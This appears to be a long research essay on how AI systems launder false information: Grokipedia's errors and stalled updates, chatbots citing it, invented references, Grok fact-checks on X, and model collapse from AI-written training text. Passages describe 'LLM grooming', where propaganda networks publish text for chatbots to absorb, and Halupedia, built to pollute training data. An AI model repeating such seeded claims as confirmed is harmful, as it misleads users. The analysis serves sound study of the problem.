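A claim about the researcher Renée DiResta shows how people can give false information credibility before a machine repeats it. DiResta writes in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* that the writers of the "Twitter Files", a series based on the company's internal documents, falsely alleged that her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. One of the writers included the allegation in 68 pages of written testimony to Congress, and Grokipedia then repeated it in her biography. The Grokipedia article also linked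 her team to Twitter's handling of stories about Hunter Biden's laptop. The testimony included a separate complaint about the laptop but did not connect it to her team.

DiResta has an obvious interest in the matter, but she also knows what her team did. Grok corrected the article about two weeks after she reported the errors. A statement's appearance in the congressional record shows only that someone submitted it.

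English Wikipedia now lists Grokipedia among its deprecated sources, according to Surf Wiki's copy of Wikipedia's article on the list. Editors generally may not cite these sources, except for uncontroversial statements the sources make about themselves. There is a good case for excluding Grokipedia even apart from its errors, because an editor who cited an article adapted from Wikipedia would be using Wikipedia to support itself. But an editor can still cite a newspaper that relied on Grokipedia without mentioning it.

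### Chatbots that cite Grokipedia

In January 2026 *The Guardian* asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, more than a dozen questions, and it cited Grokipedia nine times. Gizmodo's *LLM Brainrot Is Here* describes that test and reports that Gizmodo's own staff got the same kind of citation when they asked similar questions. ChatGPT cited Grokipedia on more obscure subjects, where few other pages could contradict a mistake, but not on subjects where the site was notorious for misinformation. OpenAI replied that its model is meant to draw on a broad range of public sources and that ChatGPT shows which ones it used.

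Ahrefs counted such citations on a larger scale. beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* quotes a report in The Verge that gives Ahrefs's early figures. Of the answers to 13.6 million prompts, more than 263,000 (about 2%) cited Grokipedia, and 2.9 million (about 21%) cited English Wikipedia. Tools from Google, Microsoft and Perplexity cited Grokipedia too. An analyst at another company told The Verge that Google's AI Overviews usually listed Grokipedia beside several other sources, while ChatGPT often listed it among its first sources.

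By March, Law had counted 356,200 citations of Grokipedia across AI systems and 24.9 million of Wikipedia, about 70 times as many. He estimated that search engines sent Wikipedia 1,615 times as many page views as Grokipedia. Relative to Wikipedia, then, Grokipedia has had far more influence on chatbots than on people who use a search engine, and many of the people it reaches will never see its pages.

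These figures may reflect a peak. Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Seeing Decline In Google Search Visibility* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Google's AI tools began to cite Grokipedia less often in late January and early February, while it was losing visibility in Google's ordinary results. The counts also do not show how often Grokipedia caused an answer to be wrong.

The encyclopedia then stopped changing. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 pages with suggested edits and found no decision on any suggestion after late April. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the text. When SpaceX went public in June, several users asked Grokipedia to add the news, and their requests were still pending in August. The site gave readers no notice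 that its articles were out of date.

Grokipedia went about five months without updates, during which a chatbot that cited the site could present an April article as current. Updates resumed in late September, but Adair's articles still had their errors in November.

Tracing a claim through Grokipedia's log of changes is also difficult because, after a mass rewrite in March, the log began to show many accepted suggestions as rejected. An earlier archive recorded ten approved edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales. The live site now lists nine of them as rejected, although the article seems to include them.

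### An invented reference with hundreds of citations

References can spread in the same way as dates. In 2017 the management scholar Anne-Wil Harzing described a nonexistent paper that nearly 400 publications had cited, "The art of writing a scientific article" by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton. The publisher Elsevier had made it up to show authors how to format a reference, and most of those who cited it had probably just failed to delete it from the template.

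A researcher who looks the paper up in a citation database sees hundreds of citations and may conclude that hundreds of people found it useful. The database doesn't show that every citation leads back to the same set of instructions.

That case involved no AI, and the title was so general that few readers could have relied on it for a fact. A chatbot's invented reference is more dangerous because it fits the argument and seems to support a specific claim. Once an author has published it, others can copy it from the reference list. Google Scholar also creates entries for works found only in other people's references, so a search for the title may appear to confirm that the work exists. The best chance to catch the error is before publication, but most of the unmatched references that Zhao and colleagues followed from bioRxiv preprints remained in the journal version.

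Two papers may share an invented reference because each author got it from a chatbot. But *GhostCite* found that invented references tend to vary from run to run, so if many papers contain the same one, with the same volume and page numbers, it is more likely to have been copied.

The journalist Charlie Savage found that Grok had filled the critical part of his Grokipedia biography with references to articles that nobody wrote and accounts of episodes that never happened. Savage (2026) reports in *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* that Grok removed most of this after one of his readers proposed an experiment. Until then, a chatbot could have cited the biography as a source for the articles' supposed contents, and the link would have worked.

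### Text published for chatbots to find

The laundering described so far is accidental, but some groups deliberately publish large amounts of text in the hope that chatbots will pick it up, a practice researchers call "LLM grooming". Generally, a network of websites repeats the same claims in slightly different words. Few people read the sites, but a search tool may find several of them and treat their agreement as confirmation. As with other copied reports, the extra copies add no independent evidence.

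Researchers disagree about how well propaganda networks can manipulate chatbots. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network in about a third of their answers. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues, in Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, tested four chatbots later that year and found a rate of about 5%. They thought the network's sites turned up mainly because there was little from better sources on those questions, and they found little sign that the network had manipulated the models.

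The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap, and both tests used models that developers have since replaced. In the August 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard, chatbots mostly debunked foreign propaganda. These results fit the view that seeded text influences chatbots most when few other pages cover the subject. The footbridge is such a case, though nobody would need a network of websites to spread a false claim about it. If only one page on the web gives a closing date, a chatbot that searches for one will probably find that page, whether its owner was lying or mistaken.

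Halupedia, an encyclopedia launched in 2026, consists entirely of entries that a model makes up when a visitor clicks on a link. Its founders started it to pollute the text that AI developers collect. Readers who know the site can enjoy it as a joke, but a search tool that returns a single paragraph may leave out every sign that the entry is invented.

### People copy one another too

An obvious reply is that none of this is special to machines. Reporters rewrite other reporters' stories, textbook authors borrow from older textbooks, and most of what anyone knows about history comes from people who weren't there. A reader who dismissed every repeated claim would reject many true ones.

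Agreement can also reflect independent knowledge. If several models name Baghdad as the capital of Iraq, they do so because a great many people in a position to know have written it down. Most of those people wrote independently, even though the models' answers are not independent of one another. The reply is right about this, so a shared origin should lower a reader's confidence only to the level that the origin deserves. If the three newspapers all copied the council's own closure order, that order would be enough evidence by itself.

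The better argument for treating AI differently is that readers may not be able to tell when repeated claims share an AI source. When two newspapers print the same Associated Press story, both normally credit the agency, so a reader can see that they are one report. People who type out a chatbot's answer have no similar habit of crediting it. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* accepts that people presented weak evidence as strong before AI, but argues that AI now produces such evidence on an industrial scale. Someone who wanted to spread a wrong date once had to write each article or persuade someone else to, but AI can now write them.

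A reader can still look for signs that reports are independent. Reports that agree on the main fact but differ in detail, because their writers talked to different people, are better evidence than reports with the same phrasing or the same mistake. The publication date also helps, since a newspaper report printed in 1987 can't have got its facts from a chatbot. A web page from 2025 could have, even if it describes events from decades earlier.

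### What rules about wording miss

Many rules on AI text cover only its wording. A resident who gets a date from a chatbot and states it in her own words complies with Wikipedia's ban on model-written prose and with the labelling rules of LessWrong and the EA Forum, even though nobody has checked the date.

*Technohybridism* uses the term "provenance laundering" for what happens when people adopt a model's formulations. Listeners judge the words by the speaker's credibility, and the speaker may no longer remember where they came from. The paper is mainly about phrases and concepts, but the same applies to a date. If the resident repeats 1987 at a council meeting a month later, she may sincerely say she has always known it, and she can't follow a disclosure rule if she has forgotten the source.

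To catch an unsupported claim, someone has to ask what it is based on. When a person answers "I read it on the history website", her neighbours can ask the website's owner where he got the year. If he says a chatbot told him, they know the newspaper feature and the Wikipedia article add no evidence, and somebody still has to check the year at the library.

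## What people do with a chatbot's verdict in a public argument

Sometimes people are open about a claim having come from a chatbot. On the social network X, a user who doubts a post can reply "@grok is this true?", and Grok, the chatbot that also writes Grokipedia, posts a public answer underneath. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports a typical wait of 59 seconds in early 2026. If the footbridge debate took place on X, a neighbour could have Grok's verdict on 1987 about a minute after asking, and everyone would know it came from Grok.

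People use a chatbot's verdict against each other. The Quint, an Indian news outlet, describes a woman who cited a survey of rural schoolchildren in an argument about Indian states. When others challenged her, she posted a screenshot of a Grok reply that supported her and included the words "no agenda, just numbers talking". Another user responded by asking a second chatbot, Perplexity, though either side could have quoted the survey instead.

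### Who asks, and about what

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted about 1.67 million English-language requests for fact-checks to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events. According to Rand's figures, Republicans were 59% more likely than Democrats to use Grok, and Democrats were 16% more likely than Republicans to use Perplexity. Users from both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, and both bots rated those posts inaccurate more often.

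*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found that 77% of users in a sample of 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025 had asked Grok only one question. The median reply had 44 views, so a verdict mainly informs the person who asked for it, unless someone shares a screenshot.

Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 182,707 conversations for *@GrokSet* and concluded that users often treat Grok as an "authoritative arbiter" in political disputes. Some of the questions have no factual answer. One user asked which of three Nigerian presidential candidates was the most competent and credible, and Grok picked Peter Obi. Grok's posts drew 37.5% fewer replies than people's posts in the same conversations. Its verdicts may have ended some arguments, or people may have ignored them.

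Wack and Warren studied 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. When Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated 51.4% of the posts true. Human fact-checkers publish far fewer confirmations. Community Notes, X's volunteer correction system, cannot display a note that says a post is accurate. Volunteers wrote notes on 15.6% of the posts people asked Grok about, but X displayed a note on only 3.3%.

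### How often the verdicts hold up

Grok's accuracy is hard to measure because professional fact-checkers often disagree. Renault and colleagues found that, on 100 posts, Grok's public answers matched the professionals' ratings 54.5% of the time, while the professionals matched each other 64.0% of the time. Wack and Warren cite a later version of the study with 188 posts, in which the figures were 57.9% for the model Grok-3 and 59.3% for the professionals. These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy. If two professionals agree on only about six posts in ten, even a perfect checker would contradict many of their ratings.

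Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts both rated and gave opposite verdicts on 13.6%. In Wack and Warren's newer sample, Perplexity agreed with about four in five of Grok's clear verdicts. That figure leaves out Grok's mixed verdicts and the posts Perplexity couldn't resolve, so it doesn't show that the bots now agree more often.

The worst documented failures concern breaking news and images. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes how Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting answers about war footage during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. Al-Monitor (2025) reports from the same study that Grok gave the location of an airport shown in an AI-generated video as Beirut, Gaza and Tehran in different answers. Grok and Perplexity both confirmed a false story that China had sent military cargo planes to Iran, so a user who checked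 one bot's answer with the other would have become more confident in the error.

Chatbots are better at identifying fakes once a person has published a fact-check, but none exists when a fake first appears. In a test by Full Fact, Grok and one Gemini model correctly identified images of Earth as AI-made by drawing on the charity's own article about them, though two other Gemini models still got it wrong.

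Grok may also be drawing volunteers away from Community Notes, whose work it could learn from. The news site Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who found that activity on Community Notes fell below its earlier trend in the three months after Grok's launch on X. Bobek and colleagues found no link between how often users asked Grok about a post and whether the post later received a helpful note. Both findings can be right, because volunteers may be leaving Community Notes as a whole without avoiding the posts that Grok has answered.

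### What a verdict does to belief

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested this in two experiments with 705 Americans. Participants rated their trust in political headlines from 1 to 5, asked a chatbot with web search about each one, and rated it again. The average changes were:

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
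|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

When the chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, people's trust in the headline fell by about as much as a correct verdict would have raised it. People were more easily persuaded to doubt a true headline than to believe a false one. The chatbot's errors were not random, so they probably involved the more confusing headlines, and no group rated the headlines twice without a chatbot. Some of the change may therefore have other causes.

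The figures also show how accurate a chatbot has to be to do more good than harm. Leaving aside inconclusive answers, the first experiment implies that average trust in true headlines rises only if the share of them the chatbot gets right exceeds

0.96 ÷ (0.93 + 0.96) ≈ 51%.

The chatbots in these experiments labelled between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly, well above that level. An older model, ChatGPT 3.5, fell far short when it checked 40 headlines for an experiment with 2,159 Americans, described in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024). *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses the data, reports that ChatGPT 3.5 caught 90% of the false headlines but gave uncertain verdicts on 65% of the true ones and labelled another 20% false. Its fact-checks did not reliably help people tell true headlines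 from false ones.

People can learn to distrust a bad chatbot, but only if they find out when it is wrong. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed hard reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer. When the researchers revealed the right answer after each conversation, participants followed an always-correct chatbot 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-correct one 38%, but the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive.

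Students in a pilot study got these questions right only 47% of the time, so people would presumably resist more on subjects they know. But few people ask a chatbot about things they already know, and a public argument seldom ends with someone revealing the right answer. The resident might cite 1987 for years without learning that the bridge stayed open to pedestrians until 1989.

### Whether the chatbot's owner matters

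He and colleagues gave participants one chatbot that relied on left-leaning outlets such as *The Guardian* and another that relied on right-leaning ones such as Fox News. Most people recognised the slant, but it had little effect on how much a verdict influenced them. The main exception was that when a chatbot correctly confirmed a politically unwelcome headline, it raised trust less if participants saw the chatbot as politically distant. Given a choice, though, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

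Renault and colleagues got a different result with real products. In their survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. But when participants knew that a check came from Grok, Republicans and Democrats responded differently. Naming Perplexity had no such effect. The most likely explanation is that many Americans have an opinion of Grok's owner, Elon Musk, whereas nobody had heard of the chatbots that He and colleagues built.

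If so, people may be judging Grok by something that has little effect on its verdicts. PsyPost reports on a study in which Grok's answers on contested claims, including those about climate change and Donald Trump's truthfulness, resembled those of other leading models. A Democrat who dismisses a verdict because it came from Grok might well have accepted the same one from ChatGPT.

### What labels change

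Tagging Grok labels its answer as AI. Experiments disagree about the effect of such labels, apparently because they measure different things. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a representative sample of British adults rated text as less accurate when it carried an AI label. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The arguments were equally persuasive whether readers believed an AI had written them, believed a human expert had, or saw no label.

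Fact-checks seem to follow the same pattern as the policy arguments. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) found in three experiments with 3,978 people that fact-checks still helped readers tell true from false when those readers knew AI was involved.

One explanation may be that a label makes readers doubt statements they have to take on trust, but doesn't weaken reasons they can assess for themselves. A label would then reduce belief in a bare "1987" more than belief in a detailed case for repairing the bridge. None of these experiments tested that explanation directly. They also can't show whether readers skip labelled text, as some writers on LessWrong fear, because survey participants read what the researchers give them.

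There is less evidence on whether people are penalized for disclosing AI use. Bobek and colleagues suggest that some users avoid asking Grok again because relying on AI in public can damage a reputation. They cite Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) on the reputational damage but did not test whether it explains the pattern on X.

A field study found no general penalty for labelled AI text. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, had a model write 1,614 Community Notes, which X marked as AI-written, and compared them with 1,332 human notes using 108,169 user ratings. Politically neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.1 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, while right-leaning raters scored both about the same. Raters also credited the AI notes with better sources and more neutral language. But they were judging helpfulness rather than accuracy, and no one's reputation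 was at stake. A resident who admits that a chatbot wrote her comment may be received less well.

### Authority or a quick check

A campaign page, Stop Citing AI's *But ChatGPT Said…*, argues that chatbot responses "are not facts" because models only predict likely words, and asks people not to send them to others "as if that's authoritative". The first argument is weak because a sentence can be true however it was produced. The page is more persuasive when it compares a chatbot to a person who has read thousands of books but can't remember where they read what, because this explains that the other side in an argument is missing the source of the claim.

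It also fits Grok's public answers. Only 30.4% of those in Wack and Warren's sample named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and the rest offered no evidence. An opponent can't examine a verdict without a specific source, and may see no better reply than to ask another bot, as happened in the dispute over the Indian survey. Critics are right that people are then arguing about which chatbot to believe instead of about schools.

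Defenders compare Grok with the help people would otherwise get. Most posts never received a Community Note, and when one did appear, it typically came 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. Few people have an expert to call. Asking a bot may also be less unpleasant than correcting a stranger oneself. That possibility motivates *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (2026), which examines the responses people get when they correct false posts.

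The philosopher Dan Williams, whose essay Hvylya summarises, points to research in which Grok's verdicts roughly matched those of professional fact-checkers when it could search the web. Indicator is more cautious and warns against relying on a single Grok verdict about fast-moving news or images of conflict, but it says the verdicts may be right more often than wrong across many cases.

The defenders' case is strongest when people use a chatbot to check claims for themselves, because a check that is usually right will improve their beliefs on average. The case is weaker when people post the verdict to win an argument. An opponent who doesn't already trust the chatbot has no reason to accept its verdict, though posting the evidence could provide one.

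### Testing a bare verdict against one with sources

Adding links to a chatbot's answer may not be enough to make people check it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions. They trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the researchers had attached the links at random, and they checked the links on fewer than 10% of the answers that had any.

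People make more use of evidence they can read immediately. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants could open the documents behind an AI verdict in the same window, and most named them as the most useful information they had. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), short passages from a source helped people check AI answers about as well as the full document did, and faster. An AI-written explanation also saved time, but people relied on it too much and made more mistakes.

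These experiments took place outside real arguments, in which people want to win and have an audience. Researchers could run a field trial on X that randomly assigns requests for Grok to check a post to one of three replies: a verdict alone, a verdict with a link, or a verdict with a link and the passage that supports or contradicts the post. A day later, they would ask the requester and others in the conversation whether they believed the post. Professional fact-checkers who hadn't seen Grok's reply would also judge the post. The researchers would record whether later replies discussed the evidence or only the bot.

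The trial's size depends on the cases that matter most, those in which Grok is wrong. The researchers would need about 390 wrong verdicts for each kind of reply to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of people who accept them. If 15% of verdicts are wrong, each group would need about 2,600 completed surveys, or 7,800 in all. Users made more than 6,000 English-language requests a day in 2025, so even if only one in twenty answered the survey, the trial would take less than a month.

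If the passage helped people reject wrong verdicts without making them doubt correct ones, platforms would have good reason to require it, and people in an argument to ask for it. If people accepted wrong verdicts just as often when shown the passage, the critics' objection would apply to sourced verdicts too.

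## Whether AI text harms the models later trained on it

An AI answer posted in public can affect people who never read the post, because developers train new models on text from the web. Suppose the resident pastes a chatbot's wrong date, 1987, into the town's online debate. A crawler, a program that downloads web pages in bulk, saves the page. A developer then includes it in the training text for a new model, which becomes slightly more likely to write 1987. Unlike a wrong date that a chatbot finds by searching the web, a date learned in training doesn't come with a link. Deleting the page also won't change a model that has already learned from it.

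Repeated rounds of training models on AI text could lead to model collapse, a loss of accuracy and variety. The risk depends more on what else developers train on, and whether anyone has checked the AI text they use, than on how much AI text is on the web.

### How much of the web AI writes

Most estimates of how much AI text is on the web start from Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of the web about once a month and supplies much of the text that developers train on. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots and scored them with two detectors. They used pages from before ChatGPT to estimate how often the detectors wrongly flag human text, and labelled test sets to estimate how often the detectors miss AI text. After correcting for both errors, they estimated that about 24% of pages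 in August 2026 contained AI-written or AI-edited text.

Three other studies counted different things. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) ran one detector on 10,000 English pages from each of 49 snapshots. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used the oldest copy of each page saved in the Internet Archive, so it measured only new pages. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, averaged the results of three detectors on 55,400 English articles.

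| Study | What it counted | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with at least 500 characters of main text, August 2026 | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, first half of 2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% |

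AI text is more common on new pages than on the web as a whole, because much of the web predates ChatGPT. The third figure is less certain than it looks. Pew Research Center reports in its methodology that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and dated pages may not be typical.

The first two figures are harder to reconcile. Visokay and colleagues estimate 33% for English-language pages, more than three times the Pew figure. They excluded the roughly 42% of pages that had little text. Even if none of those pages contained AI text, their estimate for all English-language pages would still be about 19%. The rest of the gap probably comes from their correction for missed AI text and from differences in how the two teams extracted text and set the detector's threshold.

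Graphite found that the AI share of new articles has stayed near half since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found that the share across all pages has grown faster since then, at about eight percentage points a year. Both can be true because the overall share keeps rising as long as new pages contain more AI text than old ones.

AI text is also unevenly spread. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by centrality, meaning how many other well-linked sites link to them. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages on the most central sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages on the least central, which include the sites of small businesses and local organisations. It appeared on about 6% of pages on .gov and .edu sites. A fact about a footbridge is most likely to be on one of the least central sites, where AI text is most common.

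Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between the monthly share of AI text and the rate of false statements, though with only 33 months of data they could have missed a modest one. They also found that AI pages were more similar to one another in meaning than human pages were, with an average similarity score 33% higher. A developer who trains a model on AI pages may therefore get less variety than from the same number of human pages.

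Developers filter web text before training, but the filters mostly check how it reads. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traced a page made by Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of machine-made nonsense, into FineWeb, a public training set built from Common Crawl. The page included phrases such as "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population", yet FineWeb's language filter classified it as English with 98.5% confidence. The researchers estimate that FineWeb's filters let through about 3% of such pages. A fluent paragraph with a factual error, such as the wrong year for a bridge, would presumably get through much more easily.

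### A bell curve that narrows

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made the term "model collapse" widely known. The paper distinguishes early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which the model's output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually varies much less.

A small example shows how this can happen without anyone making a mistake. Start with a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a variance of 1. Draw 100 numbers from it, calculate their mean and variance, and use these to define a new bell curve. Then draw 100 numbers from the new curve and repeat. The numbers lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so if the variance is calculated by dividing by *n*, here 100, it comes out 1% too small on average. After 100 rounds the expected variance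 is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

or about 37% of the original.

The median run ends lower than that, at about 13%, because a few runs in which the variance grows pull up the average. Statisticians often divide by *n* − 1 instead, which removes the bias and keeps the expected variance at 1. The median run still falls to about 36%, since random losses compound. Shumailov and colleagues used this unbiased version to prove that the variance eventually shrinks to zero. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that biased estimates speed up collapse, as they do here.

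Rare values disappear much faster than the variance falls. In the original curve, about one number in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the centre. Once the variance has fallen to 37% of its original value, and assuming the centre hasn't moved, only about one number in 1.4 million lies that far out.

Facts can disappear in a similar way. Suppose one text in a million gives the correct closing date for the footbridge, and each new model trains only on a million texts drawn at random from the previous model's output. The chance that none of them contains the date is

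(1 − 1/1,000,000)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

If one model's output omits the date, no later model can recover it from that output. In the same simplified process, a minority view that appears in 2% of the texts has a 98% chance of eventually dying out and a 2% chance of taking over completely, even though the process isn't biased against it. Real models also tend to favour common answers, which would lower the minority view's chances of surviving.

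### Discarding or keeping the original text

Shumailov and colleagues tested whether AI text harms later models using OPT-125m, a small language model. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for every passage, trained the next model on the replacements, and repeated the process. Later models became clearly worse at predicting real Wikipedia text when none of the original text was kept, but only slightly worse when each round included a random 10% of the original.

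Later models produced more of the text that the first model was likely to produce, but also some that it would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with architecture, while the fifth-generation model wrote about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages. Training models on earlier models' output can therefore add errors as well as remove rare material.

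Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, questioned the assumption that each round of AI text replaces the earlier training data. They trained small models from scratch on short children's stories. Prediction error rose from round to round when each model's stories replaced the earlier ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to all the earlier ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment tests the effect of keeping old data rather than the value of human writing.

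They also proved a result for linear regression, which predicts a value from a weighted sum of inputs. The first model learns from real data, and each later one learns from data that earlier models generated. If *E* is the first model's error, the error of the *n*th model is

- *E* × *n* if new data replace the old
- *E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) if new data join the old

Here *E* = σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1), where σ² is the variance of the noise in the data, *d* is the number of inputs and *T* is the number of examples added each round. The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. By the hundredth model, the error is 100 times *E* with replacement and 1.63 times *E* with accumulation.

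The difference arises because the data from round *i* make up only 1/*i* of the accumulated total, so their random errors shift the model by a correspondingly small amount. Squaring that shift gives 1/*i*². If developers discard the real data but generate a larger synthetic set each round, the error grows only as fast as the logarithm of *n*, but still without limit.

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extended the bound to a large family of statistical models. The bound limits average error, and a model can do well on average while losing rare cases. In an image experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, models trained on accumulated data kept the main differences between faces but seemed to stop generating details such as glasses. An error 64% above that of a model trained on real data is also a harm, even if it never gets worse.

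### Which assumption matches real training

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, so two teams could disagree about whether the same result showed collapse. They argue that adding AI text to existing training data is much closer to reality than replacing the old data with it, because older text stays on the internet after a model is trained. Meta trained the first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic decline is unlikely, but that models will lose some rare data and nobody yet knows how much.

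They are right about replacement, but developers don't keep everything either. They select from a growing pool in which the share of human text may fall. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, experiments with this mixed case suggest that the error levels off, but no one had proved it.

*Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as developers add more data, a result called "strong model collapse". This is compatible with the bound from Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because an error that stops falling can still stay below a fixed limit. The result would matter to a developer who hopes that more web text will keep improving a model, but it doesn't imply that the model will get steadily worse.

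Most theory also follows a single chain of models, each learning from the last. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) points out that on the real web, thousands of models draw on shared text and add to it. Hodel and West (2025) tested a simple version of this in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*. They divided a fixed amount of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models, pooled the models' output after each round and redistributed it as new training text. A single model did best at first because it had more text to learn from. Over ten rounds, four models did best on average, and the advantage of several models grew with the number of rounds. This advantage persisted when a tenth of each round's text was original.

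This is encouraging only if real models differ as much as those in the experiment, which started from separate portions of text, whereas commercial developers train on much of the same web. Hodel and West also found that larger models collapsed faster when there were only one or two of them, although their larger model had 350 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

Keeping old text can't protect facts that are newer than the text. Developers can indefinitely reuse a 2020 archive, which may contain the newspaper report that the footbridge closed to pedestrians in 1989. But if another bridge closes in 2027, a model would have to learn that date from recent pages, many of them written by AI. Accumulation therefore offers the least protection for new facts that few people write about.

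### Synthetic text that improves models

Developers now deliberately generate text to train models. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model for which a data company produced more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, mostly by rephrasing web pages. Spending on this scale suggests that developers do not consider AI text harmful merely because of its origin.

Meta's *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compared more than 1,000 models trained on different mixtures of web and synthetic text. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same prediction error five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text, and models trained only on textbook-style synthetic text did notably worse in many subjects.

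*It's All Training* (2026) reports good results from small models trained entirely on synthetic text, which the researchers built from selected source documents. The models scored higher on factual accuracy than others of their size, though they were trained on 10 to 140 times fewer tokens. One declined to answer questions about 67% of the people and things its sources didn't cover, compared with 7% for a similar model trained on the web. Asked about the footbridge, such a model would probably decline to answer, which is better than inventing a year. But it also couldn't give the year if a local newspaper had reported it and the sources didn't include that report.

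Checking synthetic data before training on it can also help. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which models trained on a verified selection of synthetic data did much better than those trained on unverified data, and in some settings better than those trained on the full human-written set. Checking adds information that the model's output lacks. For example, if a program confirms which of a model's thousand solutions to a problem are correct, the next model can learn from only those.

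A weak check may only delay the decline. *Spend Wisely* (2025) used a second model to score synthetic answers and trained on the best ones. With the same amount of synthetic data each round, performance improved at first and then fell. Increasing the amount over time mostly avoided this, though some runs still declined after very long training.

This evidence counts against treating all AI text as harmful, since a developer would do better to train on a checked AI paragraph than on an unchecked human one with the wrong date. But it doesn't show that the AI text people post online is good training data. A rephrased page keeps the information of the original, and a verified solution has passed a test, but the resident's pasted answer may have neither advantage.

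### What protective norms let a developer do

Writers and websites can make training data easier to choose by labelling AI text in a form that software can read. A developer could then leave it out or, as Dey and Donoho suggest for any reliable way of identifying synthetic data, give it less weight. But this would miss AI text without a label. If 24 pages in 100 contain AI text and half of those carry a label, removing the labelled pages leaves 12 pages with AI text among 88, or about 14%. A developer who excludes everything labelled as AI would also discard text that someone had carefully checked.

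Dated archives let a developer train only on text saved before AI writing became common, which almost certainly came from people. The date has to come from the archive, because a website can put any date on its own pages. Schaeffer and colleagues note that leading AI companies have already collected such text, so preserving it matters most to smaller developers and researchers. Researchers can also use archives to measure how often a detector wrongly flags human writing, as Visokay and colleagues did. Text saved before the cut-off doesn't cover later events.

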